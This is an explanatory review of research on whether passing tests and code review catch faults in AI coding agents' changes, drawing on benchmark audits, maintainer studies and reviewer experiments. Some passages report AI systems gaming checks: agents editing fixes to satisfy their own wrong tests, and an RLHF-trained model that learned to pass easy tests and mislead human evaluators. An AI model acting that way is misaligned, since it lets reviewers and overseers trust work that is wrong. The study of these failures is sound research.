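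Models detected 25% of the faults when they wrote tests in a fresh session from the task description alone, but only about 14% when they wrote them in the same session, after the faulty code. Giving a model both the description and the code was barely better than giving it the code alone, so the models seem to have relied on the code once they had it. Asking them to reason step by step or to check their own tests didn't close the gap. The tests often triggered the faulty behaviour without detecting it, so the researchers suspect that the expected answers in those tests were wrong, although they didn't check this directly.

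If a change has a 70% chance of being correct, as in the example, passing tests that catch 14% of faults raises that chance to 73%. Passing tests that catch 25% raises it to 76%. Real tests probably catch more, because the researchers chose faults that were hard to expose and left out every solution that crashed. The models were also mostly small. The gap between the two conditions is therefore more informative than either figure alone, and it was statistically significant for all five models.

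*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found a similar effect. When models worked from buggy code, only about 3% of the tests they wrote failed on that code and passed on the fixed version. (This is a share of tests, so it isn't comparable with the 14% of faults.) The models also wrote considerably more tests that confirmed the buggy behaviour than when they worked from fixed code.

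These results seem to conflict with those of Goel and colleagues, who found that agents' added tests caught 68% of the small bugs they had injected into finished changes, compared with 77% for the benchmark's tests. But those changes had already passed the benchmark's tests, so the agents had mostly understood the tasks, and the injected bugs didn't come from the agents' misunderstandings. An agent's tests may therefore catch small mistakes that somebody makes later, but often fail to show that the agent solved the wrong problem.

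A wrong test can also lead an agent to break correct code. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) notes that if an agent writes a test with an incorrect expectation while it is still working, it may change its repair to satisfy that test. The reviewer would then see a passing test because the code matches the incorrect expectation.

### What maintainers would merge

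For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four active maintainers of three benchmark projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 AI-written changes that had passed their tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each change or ask for revisions. The changes covered 95 tasks, for which the human fixes averaged about 17 changed lines. METR mixed in 47 of these human fixes, all of which the projects had merged, without revealing who or what had written each change. CI could not run on such old versions of the code, so METR told the maintainers that the changes had passed automated tests.

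According to METR's study, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI changes that had passed the tests. This figure is adjusted because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, and METR treats the shortfall as noise in their judgement. METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%.

On average, acceptance rates were 24.2 percentage points below test scores with the adjustment and 34.9 points below without it. These gaps imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and that the maintainers accepted about 23% of all attempts, or about four in ten of those that passed. After the adjustment, that share rises to nearly six in ten.

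A rejected change may still work correctly. Maintainers could reject a change because it didn't do what the task required, because it broke other code, or because the code was verbose or ignored the project's standards. Tests can in principle catch the first two problems but rarely the third. Code quality was noticeably worse in GPT-5's changes than in those of Anthropic's models. The high rejection rate for human fixes also seems partly a matter of taste, since maintainers rated about 85% of them as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable.

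The AI models had one attempt at each task and no chance to respond to comments, unlike most human developers. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, so current agents may do better. METR claims only that test scores overstate how many mergeable changes the models wrote, not that the models were incapable of writing them.

### Tests that fail correct changes

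OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the opposite error. At least six software engineers examined each of 138 tasks from the benchmark. In at least 59.4% of them (82 tasks), they found flaws that would make the tests reject working solutions:

- In 49 tasks, the tests insisted on one particular implementation. In one, they imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentioned, so a solution that used any other name failed.
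- In 26 tasks, the tests checked for things the description didn't ask for. The developers of one SymPy fix had solved three problems at once and tested all three, but the task described only the last.
- The other 7 had various other problems.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, not the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose them because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts, so they were bound to include many with unfair tests. The 82 flawed tasks are 16% of the full 500, but the true share may be higher because the audit did not cover the other 362.

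METR's maintainers also reviewed 31 AI changes that had failed the tests and found that a valid change had failed in only 1 of 27 tasks. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 19%. METR also did not choose these changes at random, so its result doesn't contradict OpenAI's.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but later found serious flaws in it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that a pull request's tests can be too strict because developers write them to validate one specific change. NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*, a secondhand report, says that about 30% of 731 tasks were flawed.

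Tests that reject correct changes have little effect on how likely a passing change is to be correct, but they make a failure much weaker evidence that a change is faulty. If the stronger tests in the example also fail 10% of correct changes, a passing change is still 84% likely to be correct. But 25 of the 100 changes now fail, and 7 of those (28%) are correct. If the tests catch only 20% of faulty changes, 7 of the 13 failing changes are correct, so rejecting every failed change would turn away more correct changes than faulty ones.

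A correct change can fail tests in live projects too. If the shop had an old test that expected `average_order` to crash on an empty list, a good fix would fail it. Some tests also pass and fail at random on the same code. Wang and colleagues ran suspicious tests 20 times to filter these out, but a reviewer usually sees the result of one run.

### Logs, lists, coverage figures and green marks

How much of this a reviewer can check depends on the form in which they see the result.

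| What the reviewer sees | What they can check | What they still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Full log | Which commands and tests ran, which ones CI skipped, and how a failing test failed | Whether the tests expect the right answers |
| List of passed tests | Whether particular tests ran, including older ones | What each test checks, unless they open it |
| Coverage figure | How much of the code ran during the tests | Whether any test checked the result |
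| Green mark | That the automatic checks finished without a failure | Which checks those were |

A full log is most useful when something has failed. For the `get_annotation` task, the log shows that Python could not import that name. A reviewer can then see that the tests stopped before they checked any behaviour, so the failure doesn't show whether the solution works. If the reviewer saw only a red mark, the same change would look broken.

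Reviewers can also see from the logs whether a test failed before the fix and passed after it, which is evidence that the test responds to the original problem. Goel and colleagues found few such runs for agent-written tests. Even when a test has such a run, the expected answer may be wrong. In the shop example, the agent's test would fail on the old code, which crashes, and pass on the new code whether or not zero is right.

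A list of passed tests lets a reviewer separate the tests that existed before the agent started from those it added. This matters because the older tests can't be based on the agent's misunderstanding of the task, although they may not cover the changed behaviour. If the diff edits an older test, a pass no longer shows that the code satisfies the original version.

Coverage is the share of the code, usually counted in lines, that runs during the tests. It does not measure how many faults the tests catch. In the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, average line coverage was mostly above 95%, but the tests caught only about 25% of the faults even in the best condition. Similarly, the faulty line in the unconverted password example ran during the test without causing a problem. In the strengthening study, adding tests for lines that no test had reached increased the number of tasks in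 which a passing change was found to be wrong only from 190 to 198. Adding tests aimed at plausible wrong fixes increased it to 251.

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, had 11 AI models write over 100,000 tests for 318 pieces of Java code with known bugs, working from either the buggy or the fixed version. When the models worked from correct code, those whose tests covered more also tended to catch more artificial bugs. Among sets of tests by the same model, however, the correlation between coverage and artificial bugs caught was weak, mostly below 0.2. When the code might already be buggy, coverage did not reliably indicate whether the tests would expose the bug.

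Test coverage is usually least helpful when reviewing an agent's pull request, because the code may be faulty, the agent wrote the tests from that code, and the reviewer may be comparing one of the agent's pull requests with another. Very low coverage is still useful to know about, because a test can't detect a fault in a line it never runs.

A green mark looks the same whether CI ran thousands of tests or only checked that the code builds. Wang and colleagues examined 877 changes that passed the test files the benchmark had selected, and 68 of them would have failed if the benchmark had run the rest.

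## Do passing tests make reviewers look less closely?

People often accept faulty code that has passed its tests, and some give the pass as their reason. Showing that the pass made them check less carefully is harder, because researchers would have to show a test result to some people and hide it from others judging the same code. The closest experiment, *Looks Fine to Me*, showed everyone a result, and the records of real projects mostly contain counts of comments and merges. The evidence is therefore good on how people miss defects that tests don't catch, but much weaker on whether they would have found more without seeing the test results.

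### Six small features from an unreliable agent

Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people each build six Python features with a coding agent. Each feature was a single function, such as one that adds up a member's charges. Participants read a task brief and asked the agent for the function, which it wrote straight into the file. They could then read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. The code had to pass a set of automatic checks before they could submit it. They couldn't see what the checks tested, so a pass gave them about as much information as a green mark on a pull request. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

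The experimenters controlled what the agent wrote. Each participant received two correct functions, two with a defect that the checks missed, and two with a defect that made the checks fail, along with a comment pointing out the problem. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had really done, then completed the other three.

They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39%), and recognised four more but failed to repair them. A reviewer only has to recognise a defect to reject a change, so the detection rate of 32 of 71 (45%) is more relevant to review. The visible failures have no comparable rate because nobody could move on until the checks passed.

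| Task | Silent defect | Participants who fixed it | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Drops members from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Find each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Build a waiting list | Keeps the request listed first instead of the earliest one | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
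| Merge duplicate tags | Ends up treating "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Add up members' charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

The success rate varied widely among only six defects, so 39% is a poor guide to how often people miss silent defects in general. Confidence varied much less. Participants were almost as sure of the class times task, which 11 of 12 got wrong, as of the other tasks. In 34 of the 43 cases where a silent defect survived, they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

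### What participants checked

Participants relied on the required checks alone in only 6 of the 71 cases. In the other 65 they did something more, but it often could not have exposed the defect.

For example, the agent's function for adding up charges ignores refunds, so if a member pays 40 and is then refunded 40, it returns a balance of 40 instead of zero. A participant might sensibly test a cancelled charge and see the right answer, because the function handles cancellations correctly. To find the defect, they would have to test a refund or notice the mistake in the code.

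In 23 cases, participants made only generic checks, such as rerunning the example from the brief or asking the agent to check its work. In 40, they tested something specific to the task, and in 35 of these they produced evidence that could reveal the defect. In 5 of those 35, they had the wrong output in front of them but did not realise what it meant.

Interviews after the experiment suggest that seeing the required checks pass did influence some people. One participant said that when both their own test cases and the required checks passed, "I assumed the solution was correct." Another noticed that the supplied example never mixed upper and lower case, tried mixing them, and found the defect. The first participant might have stopped at the same point without the required checks, since their own tests had passed too.

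Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. Some of the extra time presumably went on the repair, so the difference overstates how much longer they spent looking at the code. They also spent a larger share of the successful tasks without typing (62% compared with 43%). They may have been waiting for the agent, but this also fits careful reading, which a record of their actions would mostly miss even if it helped them find the defect.

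Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative than their confidence. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. But they gave these ratings after each task, so they may have felt more thorough partly because they had just found and fixed the defect.

### Experience and feedback

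More skilled programmers fixed more of their silent defects. The 6 beginners fixed 17%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39%, and the 7 advanced ones 57%. These groups are small and based on participants' ratings of their own Python skills, but the trend was statistically significant (p = 0.041). Experience with AI agents, including regularly giving them long tasks, had no detectable relationship with success. The less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident.

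The success rate rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after participants had seen their results. They checked beyond the required tests about as often as before (92%, then 91%), but recognised the defect more often (31%, then 54%). One participant said that failing a task they thought they had done well made them suspect a trap. This suggests that people check better when they learn what they missed, although practice may explain some of the improvement. Average confidence on the silent-defect tasks hardly changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

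Reviewers at work rarely get feedback this quickly. If the agent's change makes the shop's monthly report wrong, the reviewer who approved the change may not find out for months, if ever.

### After a visible failure

Dissanayake and colleagues looked at whether a failed check makes people doubt the agent on the next task too. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct function came in between. If this effect is real, a single success was enough to make people less careful again.

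The evidence for it is weak. The second group had only six people. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.046), but the published counts are inconsistent. The overall rates imply that participants fixed 14 silent defects after a visible failure, but the counts for the two groups total 13. If the missing defect belongs to the smaller group, that group's fix rate is 18% instead of 9%. The researchers call the result suggestive.

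A failure in the experiment was also easier to interpret than many real ones, because a comment explained it. In *Repeated Builds During Code Review*, Maipradit, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied 66,932 reviews from OpenStack, an open-source cloud computing platform. A build is an automatic run that assembles and tests a submitted version of the code. In 55% of the reviews that had a failed build, somebody asked for another run without changing the code. Of the versions rerun this way, 42% eventually passed. Developers therefore have some reason to treat a failed build as a glitch, and a real failure may put them on guard less than one in the experiment.

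### How far the experiment applies to code review

Every function in the experiment, including the correct ones, came with checks, so the results can't show how people would have behaved without them. The visible failures can't replace a comparison group without checks, because they differed from the silent defects in two ways. Their checks failed, and a comment described the problem.

Participants had also asked for the code themselves rather than reviewing somebody else's pull request, saw a whole function instead of a diff, and could repair what they found. Their average age was 25, and they were not recruited as professional reviewers. At least one put in less effort because the tasks felt unimportant. These differences may make the detection rate lower than it would be among experienced maintainers. But the short functions probably raised it, as did the one-page brief, which listed every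 requirement. Reviewers of real changes seldom have such a complete list.

The paper doesn't report how often participants changed code that was already correct. Without that false-alarm rate, we can't tell whether they improved in the second half because they judged the code better or because they grew more suspicious of everything the agent wrote.

### Programs that pass the easy tests

An older experiment shows that people can also be misled by tests they run themselves, particularly when a model has learned to write programs that pass simple tests. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that rewards a model for answers that people approve of, or that a second system predicts they would approve of.

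For programming, the researchers didn't have enough human ratings to train on. Evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for a problem, as a stand-in for human approval. No person rated the programs used in this training, though later accounts could give that impression.

Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering then judged programs that the model had written before and after training. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. The researchers counted a program as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem, which averaged 34 per problem.

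Training barely increased the number of correct programs, but the share of programs that the students approved rose by 14.3 percentage points. The share they misjudged rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points. Wen and colleagues call this a rise in the false positive rate, although in code review these are missed defects, not false alarms.

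The students' verdicts correlated more strongly with whether a program passed the two easy tests (0.59) than with whether it was correct (0.49). For comparison, the correlation between different students' verdicts was 0.63. After training, the model's programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for.

The students also grew more confident in their wrong verdicts, but the payments make this hard to interpret. Students earned $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence, $1 for an incorrect one, and $2 for saying they were unsure. A student with no idea would therefore earn $5 on average by claiming to be certain, which is more than the $2 for admitting doubt.

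The study used a small model, ten students and puzzle-like problems, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current agents and ordinary software. The mechanism is still relevant, because a coding agent that keeps editing until the project's tests pass also selects for code that passes them. A reviewer then learns little from seeing those tests pass, as in the earlier calculation, or from running similar ones.

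### Build results and comments on GitHub

Project records cover far more reviews than these experiments but show little about how closely reviewers read the code. Rahman and Roy (2018), in *Impact of Continuous Integration on Code Reviews*, analysed 578,000 builds from pull requests and concluded that passed builds encourage more participation in review than failed ones, but their own counts make this conclusion doubtful.

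| Build result | Builds | Builds with review comments | Share with comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 400,747 | 164,174 | 41% |
| Failed | 94,571 | 39,025 | 41% |
| Stopped with an error | 78,991 | 27,262 | 35% |
| Cancelled | 3,984 | 1,368 | 34% |

The share of builds with comments was the same for passed and failed builds. Most builds with comments had passed, but so had most builds overall. Reviewers also generally wrote the comments counted for each build between the previous build and the current one, before they could see the current build's result.

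Rahman and Roy addressed the timing in a second analysis, which checked whether the number of comments changed after the preceding build. The number changed in 8,870 pull requests, and the preceding build had passed in 64% of these. Since 69% of all builds passed, this doesn't show that a pass either attracts reviewers or deters them.

In *A Study on the Interplay between Pull Request Review and Continuous Integration Builds*, Zampetti, Bavota and colleagues (2019) examined 64,865 pull request discussions from 69 open-source projects and found that passing changes are more likely to be merged. Bernardo, da Costa and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of a Continuous Integration Service on the Delivery Time of Merged Pull Requests*, put the difference at about 1.5 times. But Zampetti and colleagues found that other aspects of the process mattered more to the decision, and developers told them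 that they sometimes merge a change that fails, for example when the only problem is a minor warning from an automatic code checker.

Higher approval rates for passing changes are not evidence of careless reading, because passing changes are better on average and a reviewer who read every line would also approve more of them.

### Why people comment less after a project adopts CI

*The silent helper* (Cassee, Vasilescu and Serebrenik, 2020) studied 685 GitHub projects that had adopted Travis CI, a widely used testing service. Developers discussed pull requests less after adopting it. They did not update their pull requests correspondingly less often, so having less work to discuss doesn't seem to explain the drop.

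One explanation is that reviewers had less need to comment. Suppose a change to the shop's `average_order` function breaks an existing test. Without CI, a reviewer has to run the tests and report the failure in a comment. CI shows the author the failure, so they can fix it without a reviewer's comment.

Other findings fit this explanation. Vasilescu and Yu found that GitHub teams with CI could accept more outside contributions without an observable loss of code quality. Bernardo and colleagues found that pull requests were merged more slowly after CI was adopted in 73% of the projects they compared on merge speed. One might expect faster merges if reviewers had started approving passing changes with little scrutiny, though a growing number of submissions could also have lengthened the wait.

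The other explanation is that reviewers look less closely. A reviewer who sees that the tests passed may read the code more quickly and miss the effect on the monthly report. This also results in one fewer comment, but the defect stays in the code. The steady number of updates doesn't rule this out, because updates that authors make after failed tests could replace the ones reviewers used to request.

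Some of the discussion may also have moved elsewhere. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Effects of Adopting Code Review Bots on Pull Requests to OSS Projects* (2021), a summary of research on automated review tools, notes that a drop in recorded comments doesn't account for what people say by email or in messages.

### Comments on the tests themselves

Test code is a better place than other code to look for reduced scrutiny. CI runs the tests but doesn't check whether their expected results are correct, so it gives reviewers less reason to stop reading them. If comments on tests fall after a project adopts CI, a reduced need for comments explains the drop less well than it would for other code.

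*Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined six large projects before and after they adopted GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service. In pull requests that changed both production and test files, reviewers commented on 36% of the production files and 27% of the test files.

Across all six projects, the balance of review comments between production and test files did not shift detectably when the projects adopted the service (p = 0.54). The researchers then excluded VSCode, a code editor whose reviewers had written only 236 of their 24,796 comments on test files. In the remaining five projects, the odds of a comment on a production file rose by about 39% relative to the odds for a test file (p = 0.007). The increase was immediate and didn't grow afterwards. VSCode is plainly unusual, but the researchers decided to exclude it after seeing how much it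 differed, so the second result is less convincing than its p-value suggests.

Results for individual projects are clearer. In the data tools Pandas and Spark, the share of changed test files that received a comment dropped at adoption, and in Spark it kept falling. In VSCode, Flink and TensorFlow, the typical share was already at or near zero, so it could hardly fall. In a sample of comments on test files from all six projects, suggestions for improving the tests and remarks about defects both became less common.

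This is some evidence that people read tests less closely once a service runs them automatically, but it comes mainly from two projects. The start date is when each project added its first GitHub Actions file, so if a project already used another CI service, its reviewers had been seeing test results for years. The researchers also kept only pull requests with at least one reviewer comment, so those where reviewers said nothing are missing.

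Sun and colleagues also warn against attributing changes in reviewers' behaviour to AI alone. The six projects adopted GitHub Actions between 2019 and 2023, so comments on tests may have been declining before agents submitted many pull requests.

### How cautious reviewers say they are

Reviewers say they don't readily accept AI-written changes once the tests pass, which may suggest that a pass doesn't make them look less closely. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 people with experience of code review, nearly half of whom had been reviewing for more than seven years. Respondents said how likely they would be to accept a change without asking for more explanation if it had passed CI. They answered for eight types of change, first for human-written and then for AI-written versions.

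| Type of change | Likely to accept from a person | Likely to accept from an AI | Rated the AI version lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% | 40.2% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% | 50.2% |
| Additional tests | 79.5% | 61.5% | 33.9% |
| Restructuring without a change in behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% | 61.1% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% | 54.0% |
| Code that does several things at once | 12.1% | 11.3% | 49.0% |
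| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% | 17.2% |
| Complex new features | 11.7% | 7.5% | 39.7% |

The gap was statistically significant for all eight. It was widest for restructuring, where the author claims that the program's behaviour is unchanged and the tests can confirm this only for the behaviour they cover. For risky changes, most respondents would want more explanation from a human author too, so the first two figures could not differ much. The last column shows that many still rated the AI version lower, for instance "very unlikely" instead of "unlikely".

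The effect of AI authorship is probably smaller than these gaps, which the researchers describe as upper bounds. The question about AI always came second and asked about additional human explanation, which may have prompted people to want some. Respondents also chose to answer a survey about AI-written pull requests, so people with strong views may be overrepresented.

Two thirds of respondents (66.5%) said they require passing CI or tests before they look at an AI-written change in detail, and 19.2% said they apply the same criteria whoever wrote the code. When asked what they now do differently, 125 of the 200 who gave a substantive answer described more active checking, such as running the code themselves or reading the tests. One said they now read new tests closely instead of skimming them, because generated tests often look thorough but check very little.

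Other evidence shows less caution. The 400 reviewers on GitHub approved more agent changes over time, though perhaps because the code improved, and some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed took passing tests as a guarantee. These were different people from those in the survey, but the conditions also differed. Survey respondents described what they believed they would do with one change and time to think about it, while the GitHub reviewers had a queue of changes to review.

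Even reviewers who keep checking after the tests pass may miss a fault. Most participants in *Looks Fine to Me* did check further, but many asked the agent for reassurance or tried inputs that the faulty code handled correctly. A reviewer who asks for more explanation or more tests can still miss the fault unless they also work out which requirement the existing tests don't check.

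## What does seeing the rest of the repository add to the diff?

A reviewer who can see the rest of the repository can check whether a change that looks right on its own breaks code elsewhere. Reviewers find understanding a change the hardest part of reviewing, and they name existing code outside the change in roughly one in fifteen of their comments on agent pull requests. Neither finding measures how many more defects they catch by looking beyond the diff. Researchers have tested extra context more directly on AI reviewers, with mixed results.

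### A change that stops gift card sales

Suppose the shop has a function that looks up how many units of a product are in the warehouse. Gift cards have no stock record, so for them the function returns `None`, Python's way of representing a missing value. A warehouse page adds up the stock of all products and crashes when it reaches a gift card. A maintainer asks an agent to fix the crash, and the agent changes one line:

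```diff
 def stock_level(product):
     record = stock.get(product.id)
     if record is None:
-        return None
+        return 0
     return record.count
```

The page now works and the total is right, because a gift card adds zero to it. The tests pass, and a reviewer who expands the diff to show the whole file finds nothing wrong there either. But the checkout, in a file that the agent didn't touch, contains this:

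```python
level = stock_level(item.product)
if level is not None and level < item.quantity:
    raise OutOfStock(item.product)
```

The checkout used `None` to recognise products that can't run out, so it skipped the stock check for gift cards. The function now returns 0, which is less than the one card the customer wants, so the checkout refuses the order.

To see this before merging, a reviewer would have to:

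1. suspect that some other code relies on `None`;
2. search the repository for `stock_level`, which turns up the first line of the checkout code, a line that looks harmless;
3. open the checkout file and read the next line;
4. know, or find out, that the shop sells products without a stock record.

A reviewer who wrote the checkout might do all of this from memory, while one new to the project might stop at the second step. A type checker, which verifies that code uses the right kinds of values, wouldn't report an error, because the checkout accepts both whole numbers and `None`. If there were a test that buys a gift card, it would fail.

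The shop's monthly report and Django's session data broke in the same way.

### What reviewers want to know

According to *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Bacchelli and Bird's (2013) study of code review at Microsoft found that the reviewer's main difficulty is understanding the change. Pascarella and colleagues (2018) studied the questions reviewers asked in three projects that use the review tool Gerrit. They found that one thing reviewers need to know about is the context a change fits into. For the shop's change, a reviewer might ask which other code calls `stock_level`.

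Both studies show what reviewers feel they lack, but not whether having it would help them catch more defects. Thongtanunam and colleagues (2016), also cited in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, provide some indirect evidence. They found that many developers review modules they have never written code for, and that the share of reviewers without expertise in a module was strongly related to its defects after release. Expertise partly consists of already knowing the repository context. But neglected modules could have both more defects and fewer experts available to review them, so the relationship may not be causal.

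Reviewers also can't learn everything they need from the code. Allamanis and colleagues (2014) point out that many coding conventions are unwritten and emerge within a codebase, so a reviewer can only infer them by reading widely. In *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, a proposal without new data, Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026) argue that reviewers often lack both the context of a change and the reasons for it. The checkout code shows that somebody treated `None` as special, but the reason may be recorded only in an old discussion, or not at all.

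### How often comments name code outside the change

*Reviewing Beyond the Change*, published in October 2026, attempts to measure how often reviewers use knowledge of the rest of the project. Its author, Sabry Farrag, collected pull requests opened between December 2024 and September 2026 in public GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. For each comment that opened a discussion on a line of code, a program picked out anything written as the name of a file, function or class and looked it up in the repository as it stood before the change. A comment counted if it named an existing item in a file that the pull request hadn't changed. One such comment read, in full, "Use rootedParentOf util function", referring to a function in a file the agent hadn't touched.

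Of 92,042 comments on agent pull requests in 2,034 projects, 6.5% named something outside the change (95% confidence interval 5.6% to 7.5%). To check for coincidental matches, Farrag looked up the same names in unrelated repositories of similar size, where 1.1% to 1.4% of the comments matched. Among comments on human pull requests in 1,845 of the same projects, 4.3% named something outside the change.

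That comparison is misleading, though, because the program missed more references in comments on human pull requests. To estimate how often the program was right and how many references it missed, Farrag had AI models judge a sample of 600 comments and had people check some of the models' labels.

| | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Comments the program counted | 6.5% | 4.3% |
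| Counted comments that were real references | 82% | 79% |
| Real references that the program found | 59% | 39% |
| Rough estimate of the true share | 9% | 9% |

The last row is the first multiplied by the second and divided by the third. It is a rough estimate because the whole sample contained just 21 missed references. The program's success rate on human pull requests could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 63%, which would put the true human share anywhere from about 15% down to 5%. The gap between 6.5% and 4.3% could come entirely from the program's errors.

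The groups also overlap. Developers opened many of the agent pull requests under their own accounts, and these received 53% of the comments. Those developers may have supplied some of the project knowledge before anyone else reviewed the code. Some of the "human" pull requests may contain agent-written code that nobody labelled.

### Larger repositories

Reviewers named outside code more often in larger repositories. On agent pull requests, the odds that a comment named outside code rose by 35% for each tenfold increase in the number of code files (interval 15% to 59%). If 4.7% of comments in one repository name outside code, about 6.2% would in a repository ten times as large. Larger repositories also contain more names that a comment could match by chance, but chance matches explained only about a quarter of the rise in percentage points.

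Most of the increase seems to happen between small repositories (fewer than about 300 code files) and mid-sized ones (300 to 3,000). Above 1,500 files, a cut-off Farrag chose after seeing the data, the estimated slope is flat but too uncertain to rule out a substantial rise or fall. After a correction for the program's errors, the overall increase in odds falls to 22%, and the interval includes no increase.

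The slope was almost the same for human pull requests. In the projects that had both kinds, each tenfold increase in size was associated with 40% higher odds for agent pull requests and 41% higher odds for human ones. Farrag's preplanned test found a slightly steeper slope for agents, by a factor of 1.15, but the difference disappeared (0.99) after adjusting for which agent wrote the change and in which month. He concludes that the evidence doesn't establish a robust difference between agents and people.

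The slope could arise because larger projects contain more existing code for reviewers to mention, or because contributors to a large project see a smaller part of it, so reviewers have to tell them about the rest. If the second explanation were the main one, the slope should be steeper for contributors who know the project less, but among human authors it barely differed between project members and others. This is a weak test, because GitHub's membership labels only roughly indicate who knows a project well. Contrary to Farrag's expectation, reviewers who belonged to the project didn't name outside code more often than other reviewers.

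None of these shares is a detection rate. If a reviewer approves the gift card change without thinking of the checkout, the program has no comment to count. If another reviewer writes "this will stop people buying gift cards", they have found the defect, but the program won't count the comment because it contains no code name.

Many of the comments it counts concern reuse and convention. In both examples Farrag quotes, nothing is broken, and the reviewer suggests an existing function that the contributor could have used or mentioned. About three quarters of the confirmed references direct the contributor to look at, reuse, follow or update the named item. These comments are useful, and some may prevent later bugs, but Mäntylä and Lassenius would probably classify many as evolvability defects.

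### How an experiment with people could test this

To measure what context adds, researchers would have to show different reviewers the same change with different amounts of surrounding code. None of the human experiments in the earlier sections did this. They used single functions, largely independent files or defects entirely within the diff. These choices suited their questions but excluded defects like the one in the checkout.

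A direct test could plant several defects of that kind and randomly give reviewers the diff alone, the diff with the complete changed files, or the whole repository with a search tool. To measure the drawbacks of looking further, it would also need correct changes and ordinary defects within the diff. People who read more code may raise more false alarms, and time spent in other files leaves less for the changed lines.

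### AI reviewers with and without extra code

Several teams have given AI models the same change with different amounts of context. The results are only suggestive for people, because a model processes whatever text is in its prompt, whereas a person decides what to open, gets tired, and may already know the project.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AACR-Bench*, collected 200 pull requests from 50 popular projects in ten programming languages. They built an answer key of 1,505 valid review comments, 391 of which came from the original human reviews. AI models wrote the others, and a team of about 80 experienced software engineers confirmed they were correct. The engineers also marked how much code a reviewer would need to see to make each comment.

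| Code needed | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The block of changed lines alone | 754 | 50% |
| The rest of the same file | 518 | 34% |
| Other files, or information about the pull request | 233 | 15% |

By this count, half of the valid comments need something beyond the block of changed lines, but only about one in seven needs anything beyond the file. The count includes only issues that somebody found, so if people and models both miss cross-file problems more often than others, the true share of such problems is higher.

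Zhang and colleagues then had five AI models review the changes, first with only the changed lines, the title and the description. In two further set-ups, an automatic search added three pieces of code from the repository. One search picked code that shared words with the change, and the other picked code with a similar meaning. These are the shares of the 233 wider issues that each model found:

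| Model | No added code | Added code with shared words | Added code with similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 42.9% | 40.3% | 41.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.6% | 38.6% | 40.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 36.9% | 34.3% | 33.1% |
| GLM-4.7 | 21.0% | 19.3% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 17.6% | 19.3% | 18.5% |

The added code made almost no difference. The largest change, DeepSeek's drop from 36.9% to 33.1%, is nine comments out of 233.

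A model can find 43% of these issues without the code that the engineers considered necessary. One reason may be that all five models had helped to write the answer key, which favours the kinds of issue they notice. Another is that a reviewer can often suspect a problem from the diff and needs the repository only to confirm it. Anybody who sees `return None` become `return 0` can ask whether other code relies on the old value. If it does, the reviewer has found a real defect, and otherwise the author spends a few minutes on a false alarm.

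The paper also contains an error that makes context look more harmful than it was. Zhang and colleagues report that the shared-words search sharply reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall score, but the figure seems to belong to DeepSeek. The breakdown by type of issue implies that Claude found 43.6% of all issues with that search, but the summary lists 35.8%. The other four models' results are also listed under the wrong names. With the results matched to the right models, neither search changes any model's overall score by as much as one percentage point.

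### Wrong comments from irrelevant code

The added code may still have caused some wrong comments, even though the averages hardly moved. In one case Zhang and colleagues describe, a pull request to Nextcloud, a file-sharing program, started using a component called `IConfig`. The search supplied a fragment of a translation file, the text `function()` and the number 33319. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then warned that the file might not import `IConfig`. It could have checked this by reading the top of the same file, which the search hadn't supplied.

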